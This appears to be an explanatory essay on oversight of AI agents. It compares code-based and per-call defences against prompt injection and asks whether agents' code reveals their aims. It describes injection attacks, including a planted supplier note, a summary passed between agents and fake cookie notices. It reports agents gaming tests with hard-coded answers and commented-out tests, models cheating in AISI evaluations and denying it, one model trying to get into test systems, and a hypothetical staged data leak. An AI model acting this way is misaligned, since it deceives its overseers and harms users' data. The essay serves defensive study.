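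Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call. A policy for `send_file` might require a trusted recipient. Bob's real address also comes from the notes, so it has the same source label as a false address would. The system therefore has to verify the address another way, such as against a list of known contacts, or ask the user. People then see only the cases that the policy can't settle, but some of those will be harmless.

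CaMeL would probably have prevented the invoice violation. The supplier's note would have gone to the quarantined model, and the privileged model would have written its program from the request for totals. This protection assumes the privileged model can be trusted. If that model misunderstood the request or had a harmful aim, only the policies could block the resulting actions.

Those policies are harder to write than they look. Suppose a policy says that only finance staff may read the invoice rows. The totals are computed from the rows, so they inherit the restriction, and the interpreter also blocks the agent from sending them to the auditor. To let the auditor see the totals, someone has to add an exception that releases them but not the rows.

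### CaMeL's results and revisions

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the original evaluation of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks on agents that handle banking, office work, chat and travel. CaMeL let through one attack in 1,926 across two models. The share of users' tasks that the agents completed ranged from 1.4% on travel with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 81.4% on office work with o4-mini.

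Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with newer models and with several agents working together. They found a gap that opens when one protected agent gives instructions to another. In their example, a user wants a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague named Julie on Slack. A coordinating agent gets the data from a database agent, has it summarised and passes it to a messaging agent:

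```
info = sql_agent("Get the applicant data")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise this", info)
messaging_agent(f"Send this to Julie on Slack: {summary}")
```

The messaging agent treats everything in that last message as a request from its user, including any hidden instructions that survived in the summary. In the test, it wrote a program that sent the data to Julie and also emailed it to an outside address. The other two agents wrote the same programs whether or not the attack was present, so a person who reviewed only the coordinator's program would have seen nothing wrong.

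The researchers' revision, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

Much of that average comes from older models. Without protection, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, compared with 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks adapted to a particular model still succeed against every frontier model, so a fixed benchmark may understate CaMeL's value for the newest ones. On a separate set of industrial tasks, protecting each agent individually with CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 points on average and by 13.4 points for the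 two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered those two models' task success by less than one additional point.

Part of the difficulty is that CaMeL's privileged model must write code to handle data it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can work out a tool's output format by looking at the output, whereas CaMeL needs the format in advance. The difficulty is much greater when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a complete program before any model looked at the screen, with branches for whatever might appear. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models working normally.

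The case for readable code assumes this arrangement, in which the whole plan is in one text before the agent acts. But the texts are long. CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged 52 lines, and those for operating a computer averaged 213 lines with about 40 branches, roughly half of which never ran. At the Solana developers' pace of six lines a minute, a reviewer would need about nine minutes for an average AgentDojo program and 35 for an average computer-operating one.

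A branch can be unsafe to take even if it was written in advance. Foerster and colleagues put fake cookie notices in advertisements, and the agent followed its planned step for closing such notices and clicked through to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering because the attacker chooses which part of the plan runs without adding anything to it. CaMeL's usual remedy, a policy on the tool call, is hard to apply here because a click at a given point on a screen could do many different things.

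### Checking the whole plan in advance

CaMeL applies its policies during the run, so a program can do most of its work before a forbidden step stops it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the whole program before it starts. It turns the program into a map of its possible steps, including every branch, and labels each step with the tool it calls and the sources of the arguments. Software called a model checker then searches all the routes through the map for one that breaks a rule.

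Rules can cover the order of events as well as single calls. In the researchers' example, an agent helps a security team, and one rule forbids it to cut a computer off from the network before someone approves. Another requires it to eventually resolve or escalate every incident it opens. If the model checker finds a path through the program that breaks a rule, the agent receives a description of that path and can rewrite the program. A person needs to see only the programs that the agent fails to repair.

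Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe programs for this setting, each breaking a different rule, and CaMeLoT caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen rules that its policies can't easily express. In a more realistic test, they asked an agent to isolate a computer and skip the approval because time was short. The agent's program left out the approval, and CaMeLoT rejected it.

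The advance check reproduced only 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies the researchers considered, because the other six depend on facts that emerge only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file. Both systems also blocked 17 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks in a test without attacks. Those tasks would either fail or reach a person as false alarms, which is a substantial burden when real attacks are rare.

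### Making the compiler refuse

Odersky and colleagues also check programs before they run, but they use a compiler, the software that translates a program into a form a computer can run. Their system, TACIT, has the agent write in Scala, whose compiler can track capabilities, which are values a program must hold to use resources such as a folder or a network connection. The harness gives the program only the capabilities its task requires, and the compiler rejects code that tries to use any others.

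The compiler can also require a function to be pure, meaning that it has no side effects. It can compute a result from its input but can't write to a file, send a message or change anything outside itself. TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper called `Classified` that accepts only pure functions. This example adapts one of the paper's to the invoices, where `outbox` is a file that the auditor can read:

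```
val rows = readClassified("invoices_march.csv")
val count = rows.map { text => text.linesIterator.size }
rows.map { text => outbox.write(text) }
```

The middle line of code applies a function that counts the lines in the secret text. The function uses no capabilities, so the compiler gives it the type `String -> Int`, meaning a pure function from text to a whole number. This line of code is acceptable, and its result stays inside a `Classified` wrapper.

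The function on the last line writes the text to the outbox. Its type is `String ->{outbox} Unit`, where the braces list the capabilities it uses and `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. The wrapper accepts only functions that use no capabilities, so the compiler reports an error and none of the three lines runs. Renaming variables wouldn't get the code past this check, because the compiler tracks the capability itself. TACIT also bans the Scala features that could break this tracking.

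If the agent prints `count`, it sees only a row of asterisks, while the user sees the number through a separate channel. The agent can also have a trusted model summarise secret text, and the summary stays wrapped too. TACIT therefore requires much weaker assumptions about the agent than CaMeL does. Odersky and colleagues treat the model as a possible attacker, and the compiler would reject the last line whether the agent wrote it by mistake, on an attacker's instructions or to pursue its own aim.

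The totals would be wrapped too, so the agent couldn't send them to the auditor unless the harness had a function that released them. A developer could write one that accepts a few numbers and nothing else.

### How TACIT performed

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets, such as access keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 hidden-instruction attacks, then added 11 requests in which the user tried to extract the secrets. They ran two models through all 131 trials, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them unwrapped.

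| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with no leak, wrapped | 100% | 100% |
| Trials with no leak, unwrapped | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, wrapped | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, unwrapped | 83.3% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 direct requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2 of them. The wrapper stopped these leaks without making the agents less useful. Claude completed many more tasks with the wrapper, but this may be due to the set-up, since without the wrapper it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

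On AgentDojo, TACIT let through one attack in 1,926, the same number as CaMeL. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker had recommended another. Odersky and colleagues say that the two systems completed comparable shares of users' tasks, which is true of some areas but not others:

| | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini |
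|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Chat | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

With o4-mini, TACIT completed far fewer office and chat tasks than CaMeL. But agents performed about as well writing Scala as they did making ordinary tool calls. On simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with TACIT. The one model tested on repairing real software solved 41.7% of the problems with TACIT, compared with 43.3% using ordinary tool calls. The compiler rejected fewer than 8% of the customer-service programs, and agents usually fixed those in one or two attempts.

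TACIT doesn't stop every leak. A program could reveal a little about a secret through how long it takes to run. If the harness lets the agent start other software, the compiler can't check what that software does, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox. They also haven't yet given a full mathematical proof that the restricted language provides the guarantees they claim, although proofs exist for the capability tracking it relies on.

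*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, extends the idea. A LACUNA program can contain a request such as "find the primes in this list", together with the type of result it needs. When the program reaches the request, a model writes code for it, and the compiler checks that code against the surrounding program and accepts or rejects it as a whole. In one example, an agent's code takes 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100. An unchecked Python program could have changed the balance before the error appeared.

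On a benchmark of difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the model's code. LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 customer service tasks, about as many as an ordinary agent. Rejecting a whole piece of code prevents half-finished work only when the compiler can detect the fault. Code that compiles may still fail midway, for example because a website is down.

### Why some safe programs fail the checks

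An ideal checker would accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one. Rice's theorem, published by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, rules this out. It says that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A two-line program shows why:

```
run(other_program)
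send_file("report.csv", to="auditor")
```

Suppose a script runs `other_program`, which sends nothing itself, and then sends a file. The file goes out only if `other_program` finishes. A checker that could always determine whether the file goes out could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

The theorem doesn't rule out useful checks, because a checker can reject programs it can't verify or accept only a simpler language. Where TACIT requires a pure function, its compiler would reject a function that writes "started" to the outbox before counting the invoice rows, even though that word reveals nothing about them. CaMeLoT treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject a program because of an execution path that could never occur. CaMeL accepts only a reduced form of Python, in which agents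 can't define their own functions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even this reduced Python is too hard to analyse and proposes replacing it with a language designed for security.

A check made during the run avoids the problem because it examines the actual file and recipient when the program reaches `send_file`, instead of predicting them. It works just as well if the agent calls `send_file` directly.

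### Checking ordinary tool calls

Two systems from late 2026 check tool calls directly, without requiring the agent to act through code. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, which gives each agent in a team of coding agents its own permissions. Before any agent opens a file, a model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files and proposes the permissions the task needs. Ordinary software then fixes these as an upper limit. When a coordinating agent delegates work, the harness gives the other agent some of these permissions and checks each of that agent's later calls against them.

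In the researchers' example, one agent runs a project's tests and another edits the code. An attacker has made the tests print a request to replace a security key. The request looks like routine maintenance, and the task as a whole requires permission to edit code. But the agent that reads the request has permission only to run tests, so the harness blocks its attempt to replace the key.

Bouras and colleagues ran five small repair tasks with attacks hidden in five places, 75 runs for each kind of protection:

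| | Attacks that took effect | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One set of permissions per task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

CapScope let through far fewer attacks than task-wide permissions did, and agents using it completed at least as many repairs. It took longer, partly because blocked agents kept trying. The three attacks that CapScope let through all came from an instruction file that the agents load automatically. The test used one fairly small model, and the researchers had switched off the option to ask a user for more permissions. An agent allowed to read one file and write to another can still copy data between them, so CapScope would not have stopped the invoice violation.

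LEANGUARD also takes earlier events into account. A developer writes the policy in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the harness allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

```
at least one rule permits the call
every requirement that applies is met
no prohibition applies
no check ends in an error
```

Rules can depend on earlier events, such as whether the agent looked up an order before changing it or whether the customer confirmed this exact change. Each confirmation works only once and only for the details the customer saw. Sankar and colleagues proved that the software allows a call only when the policy permits it, whatever happened earlier.

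They tested it with five small and medium-sized Qwen models on simulated customer service. Without LEANGUARD, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke the policy and took effect. With it, they made none. When LEANGUARD also explained its refusals, task success was 70.9%, compared with 72.7% without any guard, a difference small enough to be chance. (A model played the customer on the confirmation screen, so the test says little about how well people would use it.)

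On a benchmark of attacks, LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the researchers had given the agents permission only to read data, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The fairest test was in telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely required changing data. The success rate of direct attacks there fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and the completion rate for legitimate tasks barely fell.

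### What code adds to the checks

The studies used different models, tasks and attacks, so their success rates don't show which system is best. Their guarantees are easier to compare, provided that the policies are right and the software has no faults:

| System | Needs code | When it decides | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Yes | Plan fixed before reading data, policies at each call | Hidden instructions can't add steps, and labelled data goes only where policy allows |
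| CaMeLoT | Yes | Before the program runs | No route through the program breaks a rule that the check covers |
| TACIT | Yes | Before each program runs | Code can't use resources it wasn't given or pass wrapped data to them |
| CapScope | No | At each call | No agent makes a call outside its own permissions |
| LEANGUARD | No | At each call | No call runs if the policy forbids it, given what has happened so far |

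Code helps most with tracking data. Limiting which tools an agent uses, enforcing the order of past events and requiring a confirmation can all be done without it. With ordinary tool calls, the model writes each argument itself, so the harness can't reliably determine which earlier result an argument came from. That is why Hossain and colleagues' monitor would treat a file of totals as no safer than a file of raw rows. In a program, the data passes from one variable to another, and an interpreter or compiler can track it exactly.

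Even this advantage doesn't always require a complete program. Foerster and colleagues describe Fides, a relative of CaMeL in which the planner chooses one action at a time. The harness lets the planner refer to tool results but hides their contents, so they can't influence it. An agent could do this with tool calls whose arguments are references to stored data, such as `rows_from: "invoices_march"` in the invoice example.

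Code's other advantage is that a checker can look ahead. LEANGUARD can stop an agent from closing an incident that nobody has investigated, but when the agent opens an incident, LEANGUARD can't determine whether the agent will ever close it. CaMeLoT can, if the same program opens and closes the incident. An agent that writes short programs, as Mak and colleagues' agents did, would lose much of this benefit.

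A company can use both approaches. A compiler can check the program before it runs, and the company can still check each tool call as it happens because the calls pass through the harness.

### Permitted harm and the people who write the rules

All of these systems allow some harmful actions, because a rule can only forbid what its author thought of. Odersky and colleagues don't try to prevent wrong answers, so an agent with permission to write a summary could write a false one. LEANGUARD checks tool calls but not what the agent tells the user. In customer service and travel, attacks that caused harm through the agent's reply still succeeded 30.2% of the time, compared with 41.0% without it. CapScope may let an agent run a project's tests, and the tests can run any code in the project.

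The invoice violation is especially hard to cover with a general policy, because only this user's request rules it out. For such cases, CaMeLoT has an optional step in which a model turns the user's request into rules for that task. The model must choose from a fixed set of forms, such as "this tool may run only after that one", and ordinary software translates its choices into logic. "Send totals only" would probably not fit one of these forms unless a developer had already defined a label that distinguishes totals from rows.

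Someone also has to write and maintain the general rules. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and warn that users may tire of the remaining approval prompts. Willison is enthusiastic about CaMeL but nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, which he finds difficult himself. Sankar and colleagues had an AI tool draft their customer-service policies and corrected the drafts by hand. Their proofs show only that the software follows the rules, so they can't catch a rule that misstates what the company meant.

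People can at least review a policy just once, without an agent waiting for an answer. The customer-service policies have 45 rules in 583 lines and cover 43 tools. Reading them at six lines a minute would take a little over an hour and a half, and the same rules then apply to every call. TACIT's reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala, with a few hundred more for each kind of work. Reviewers have to find mistakes in any of these lines by reading code, and a mistake they miss also applies to every call.

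## What code reveals about an agent's intentions

Automatic checks can stop an agent from sending data to the wrong place even if nobody knows why it tried. People who want readable code so that they can oversee an agent's intentions also hope to learn what the agent was trying to achieve, which would help them predict what it will do next and decide whether to keep using it.

### Intended outcomes and side effects

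The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three uses of the word: intending to do something later, doing something intentionally, and the intention with which someone acts. The last is closest to what a reviewer wants to know. In this sense, an agent's intention is the outcome it acts to bring about, as opposed to a side effect.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether an agent intended an outcome. The agent intended it if some other action would have suited the agent just as well, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he wouldn't start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice were certain to lose her car anyway,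 he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would do so.

An agent intends the means it chooses as well as its ends. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can finish fetching coffee intends to stay on, because it wouldn't resist if nobody could switch it off. An agent can also deserve blame for side effects. The encyclopedia describes someone who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after learning that the water is poisoned. He doesn't want to harm the people inside, but most of us would say he poisons them intentionally.

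For a single action, the formal definition comes down to this comparison:

```
E[U | a]  ≤  E[U | b, with o guaranteed]
```

Here *a* is the action the agent took, *b* is another it could have taken, and *o* is the outcome in question. *U* measures how good the result is for the agent, and *E* is the average over what the agent thinks might happen. The outcome must also contain nothing unnecessary, so "getting the money and destroying the car" doesn't count as Bob's intention.

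Suppose two agents send the raw invoice rows to the auditor. One wants the auditor to have the rows. The other wants only to deliver a report but has carelessly saved the wrong table. In the table below, *U* is 1 if the agent gets what it wants and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Wants the auditor to have the rows | Wants only to deliver a report |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the rows as the report | 1 | 1 |
| Sends nothing | 0 | 0 |
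| Sends nothing, but the auditor already has the rows | 1 | 0 |
| Sends nothing, but the auditor already has a report of totals | 0 | 1 |

The leaking agent and the careless agent could have written the same ten-line program. If the auditor already had the rows, the leaking agent would do just as well by sending nothing, so it intended the leak. The careless agent would still have a report to deliver, so its leak was a side effect.

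Reviewers can't look up an agent's *U*, but they can change the situation and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues apply this test to an agent that had learned a video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so it hadn't been trying to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course.

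A reviewer who wanted to test the invoice agent this way would have to give it the task again with the auditor already holding the rows. (A dry run wouldn't help, because it repeats the program and not the agent's decision to write it.) The program on the approval screen is only one of the two observations the test requires. Occasionally, a program contains a branch that supplies the other:

```
if not can_read("auditor", "invoices_march"):
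    send_file("report.csv", to="auditor")
```

This program sends the file only if the auditor can't already read the invoice table. A careful reviewer would wonder why the auditor's access matters for a report of totals.

### Whether the test works on language models

People disagree about whether language models have intentions. Ward and colleagues cite a warning by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan against using words such as "believes" and "intends" for them. They respond by defining intention through behaviour that anyone can test, and they tested GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. It recommended the aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was on its way. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

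In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach anyone to make it. Or the extra sentence may have led the model to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. We can't tell from the responses alone which explanation is right, because changing a prompt to guarantee an outcome can also change how the model interprets the task.

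The test is exact only for an agent that always chooses the best action for its goals, whatever the circumstances, and changes course only when it gains by doing so. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how well language models fit this description. Their mathematics also covers only single decisions, but agents make many in a row.

These are good reasons to be cautious about any one verdict, but the idea can still be useful for oversight. A reviewer who knows which outcome an agent keeps pursuing when circumstances change can predict its behavior without settling whether models have minds.

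### When the code reveals the aim

Sometimes one program is enough. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to write a function that adds up numbers and to make the project's tests pass. One test is wrong, because it expects 4 + 4 to be 9. The agent writes:

```
def total(numbers):
    answers = {(2, 3): 5, (4, 4): 9}
    return answers[tuple(numbers)]
```

This function looks up the answers that the tests expect, including the wrong one, instead of adding its inputs. It fails on any other input, so it has hardly any use except to pass these tests. A reviewer has to know what the tests are to see this, since programmers also use lookup tables for innocent purposes such as storing tax rates. Even then, the code reveals only the agent's immediate aim. The agent may have been trying to deceive the user, or it may have taken "make the tests pass" as the most important instruction.

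Other code is compatible with quite different aims. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, give the example of an agent that runs a command like this one and then runs the tests:

```
sed -i '22 s/^/# /' test.py
```

The command puts a # at the start of line 22 of the test file, so Python skips that line. The agent may be checking whether everything else works, as a human programmer might, or it may be switching off a test it can't pass. The reviewer could see that the change was meant to be temporary if the same program later removed the #, but would have to guess if the agent left that step for another program.

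How much a program reveals about an agent's aim depends on how often agents with other aims would write it. Suppose one agent in 1,000 wants to leak the invoice rows and always writes the harmful version of the program, while one in 200 of the others writes it by mistake. Among 1,000 agents, one leaker and about five careless agents would write it. A reviewer who concluded from the program that the agent meant to leak the data would be right about one time in six, although refusing the program would be right every time. These figures are invented, but mistakes are probably much more common than sabotage, so a harmful program will often be weak evidence of a harmful aim.

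### Names and comments are claims

An agent can write anything in comments and variable names, where reviewers naturally look for its purpose, without changing what the program does. The computer ignores comments and treats variable names as arbitrary labels. Suppose the agent adds the comment "Share only the summary totals with the auditor" to the version of the invoice program that calls the full table `summary`. The name and the comment are both false claims by the agent. The name `write_file` is more reliable because the developer chose it, and the agent can't change what the tool does by describing it differently. A reviewer can separate claims from behaviour by imagining the program without its comments and with every variable called *a*, *b* or *c*. Here, that leaves a program that reads the invoice table and saves it in a file.

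Writing for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that anyone who treats an agent as a possible adversary should not trust its reasoning, actions or outputs. He also notes that current agents still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. For now, the comments in an agent's code may often be honest, but a reviewer shouldn't approve a program because of them.

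False claims can be useful to a reviewer who checks them. The comment about totals contradicts the code, which gives the reviewer a reason to refuse the program and ask questions, but it doesn't show whether the agent lied or mixed up its tables.

### A harness that demands reasons

EPISTEME, a system that Bobadilla and colleagues built, requires agents to make such claims and tests some of them. Its harness runs a shell command only if the agent declares a type and a reason. Three of the seven types are for commands that only observe: collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work. The other four are for commands that change something: setting up, making a lasting change, reverting a change and cleaning up. The reason is free text of at least 20 characters and should explain why the agent wants to run the command.

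The harness compares the project's files before and after each command. If a command declared as read-only changed a file, the harness records a contradiction. It gives a weaker warning if the text of a command declared as read-only looks like it could change something, and it separately flags any change to protected files such as tests. It records all this in a journal outside the agent's workspace, so the agent can't edit it. The commands run in a sandbox without network access.

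Suppose the agent labels the `sed` command above as hypothesis testing. The harness detects that the test file has changed and records a contradiction. It would record one even if the agent really were experimenting, because actions of that type are supposed to be read-only. Bobadilla and colleagues acknowledge that a contradiction proves only that the declared type was false, not that the agent cheated.

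EPISTEME was tested on ImpossibleBench, a set of 206 programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. The right response is to report the faulty test. Two models with publicly available weights, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, attempted every task. The harness recorded its findings without acting on them or showing them to the agents. Two people then read the reasons given for each cheat and judged whether those reasons disclosed it.

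| | Qwen3-235B | Mistral Large 3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 197 | 203 | 400 |
| Runs with cheating | 18 | 31 | 49 |
| Declared reason disclosed the cheat | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Effects contradicted the declared type | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The agents often gave frank reasons. One disclosed a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". Bobadilla and colleagues report that the journal exposed 90% of the cheating runs (95% confidence interval 78% to 96%). The harness's check on effects found a contradiction in three runs, but the agents had already disclosed the cheat in all three. If the agents had given misleading reasons and otherwise behaved the same way, the journal would have exposed only those 3 of the 49 cheating runs.

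The check had few opportunities to find anything. In 33 of the 49 runs, the agent tailored its code to the faulty tests, always with a file-editing tool. EPISTEME automatically assigns these edits the type "lasting change", so the agent makes no claim that the check could contradict. Bobadilla and colleagues suggest requiring agents to declare a type for edits too. That might catch an agent that passed off a change to the tests as an experiment. It would hardly help with the lookup table, because the table really is a lasting change to the code the user asked for, and the declared type would match its effects.

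In three of the five runs that escaped, the agent edited a test and gave a reason that only described the problem, such as "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." In the other two, the agent gave a general reason for changing its code. One of these programs contained hard-coded answers for three test inputs, which the agent's reason didn't mention but a reviewer could have noticed by comparing the code with the tests.

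Finding cheating would also be harder than the 90% suggests. The people who judged the reasons looked only at calls that carried out a cheat. A reviewer would have to find those calls among all the calls in a run, typically 8 with Qwen and 16 with Mistral, but sometimes over 100. The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate for honest runs, or compare the reasons with what people could have learned from the code alone.

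The results depend mainly on these models not hiding what they were doing, and newer models aren't always so open. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined cheating in tests of hacking skill, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters within set rules. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and AISI doesn't assume that cheating implies an intention to deceive.

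Agents may answer more candidly when asked for a reason before each command than when asked about a whole run afterwards. But these studies also used different models and tasks, so they can't establish this.

EPISTEME would do little about the invoice program even if the harness could observe what the agent sent. The agent could declare a lasting change and give "Send the auditor the March report" as its reason. The effects would match the declared type, and the reason would be true but incomplete.

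### Code compared with visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a reviewer or another model can read it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this makes it possible to look for an intention to misbehave, though the method is imperfect and may be fragile. In the invoice case, the agent might write "the supplier's note asks for the full rows, so I'll include them". The reviewer would learn from that sentence that the agent was following someone else's instructions, which the program can't show.

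Reasoning can also show that an agent knew what it was doing. AISI describes models that considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The code for that action would look the same whether or not the model had considered the question.

A model can act on an aim it never mentions in its reasoning, but it can't make a program send a file without writing code that sends it, though it can hide that code in another function or a later program. Code is therefore better evidence of what will happen, though reasoning may be better evidence of why. In AISI's tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, decides how much reasoning to write and seldom wrote any for the action that broke the rules.

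*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that models' reasoning sometimes helped reveal cheating because it contained code. The models were trained with faulty rewards that encouraged cheating, and other models monitored their reasoning. On programming tasks, the monitors correctly flagged cheating when the reasoning included a draft of the solution, which they could check against the question. In some runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which gave the monitors nothing to check.

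Jordan Taylor, a researcher at AISI, wrote in May 2026 that people can usually catch AIs that deliberately do bad things, for example because the AIs admit it or their written reasoning shows it. He presented this as a personal view and warned that oversight may become harder. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which is one of the trends discussed in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Penalising agents for whatever reviewers flag could also teach them to conceal their aims because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, repeated selection favours runs that evade the monitor.

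If visible reasoning becomes less informative, reviewers will have to rely more on actions, and readable code will matter more. But code won't replace the lost information, because a program doesn't show why the agent wrote it. Requiring programs might even reduce the amount of reasoning available. An agent that makes ten separate tool calls can write a few sentences before each one, but if it puts all ten in one program, it may explain itself only once. None of these studies measured this effect.

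### Whether overseers need to know the aim

One view is that reviewers should ignore intentions and judge only what an action will do, which is in line with Anthropic's remark about blocking actions whatever their cause. The harness can record effects independently, whereas reasons come from the agent. Reviewers also don't have to settle whether language models intend anything, or guess at motives from a few lines of code.

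Bobadilla and colleagues' experiment gives this view some support. They identified all 49 cheating runs mechanically, by checking whether the agent had changed the test file or tailored its code to the faulty tests. They didn't need the declared reasons, which disclosed only 44 of the cheats. This method worked because the researchers had made the tests impossible, so they knew that no honest solution could pass. Users rarely have such a clear standard for judging an agent's work.

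Judging programs by their effects is difficult because a long plan may do no harm until its last step. Suppose an agent with access to a company's accounts writes three programs over three months. In March it adds a new address to the list of audit contacts. In April it adds suppliers' bank details to a monthly report that stays inside the company. In May it arranges for everyone on the audit list to receive the report. Each program has an ordinary explanation, and the first two do no harm. A reviewer who judges the May program alone sees a routine report going to an approved list.

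Someone who favours judging effects can reply that reviewers should look at accumulated effects, as some automatic monitors do. A monitor that had kept a record since March and had a rule about bank details leaving the company would stop the May program, but it wouldn't warn anyone in March or April. A reviewer who knew in March what the agent intended could stop it from using the accounts at all.

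The philosopher Michael Bratman's (1987) account of intentions suggests that the code might not help in March either. He treats intentions as parts of plans that are usually incomplete when people adopt them. Someone who intends to visit a friend in another city next month may not have decided how to travel, but the intention leads them to look for a way and avoid conflicting arrangements. An agent that meant to get the bank details out could likewise add the contact before working out the other steps. Even an honestly written program wouldn't contain the whole plan, because the agent wouldn't have finished making it.

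Language models may not carry plans forward in this way. A model keeps only what the harness gives it from one call to the next, so a three-month plan would have to be stored in the conversation history, a file, a saved program or some other record that reviewers could search. But if training had given an agent a lasting tendency to seek the same outcome, it might work out the next step afresh each time and leave no written plan for reviewers to find.

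Reviewers can learn something about that tendency when they refuse a program. An agent that saved the wrong table by mistake should accept the correction and send the totals, but one that wants the auditor to have the rows may try again by another route, perhaps by uploading them to a shared folder. This is close to Ward and colleagues' test, except that the reviewer blocks the outcome instead of guaranteeing it. AISI found that models often tried several ways of cheating, sometimes within one run. When a configuration error made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

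When an agent keeps trying after a refusal, a reviewer can infer that another refusal may not be enough to stop it. This doesn't prove that the agent means harm, since an overeager agent may also keep trying for the user's sake. The reviewer needs to see earlier refused requests beside the new one to notice the pattern, and a harness can show them for tool calls as easily as for programs.
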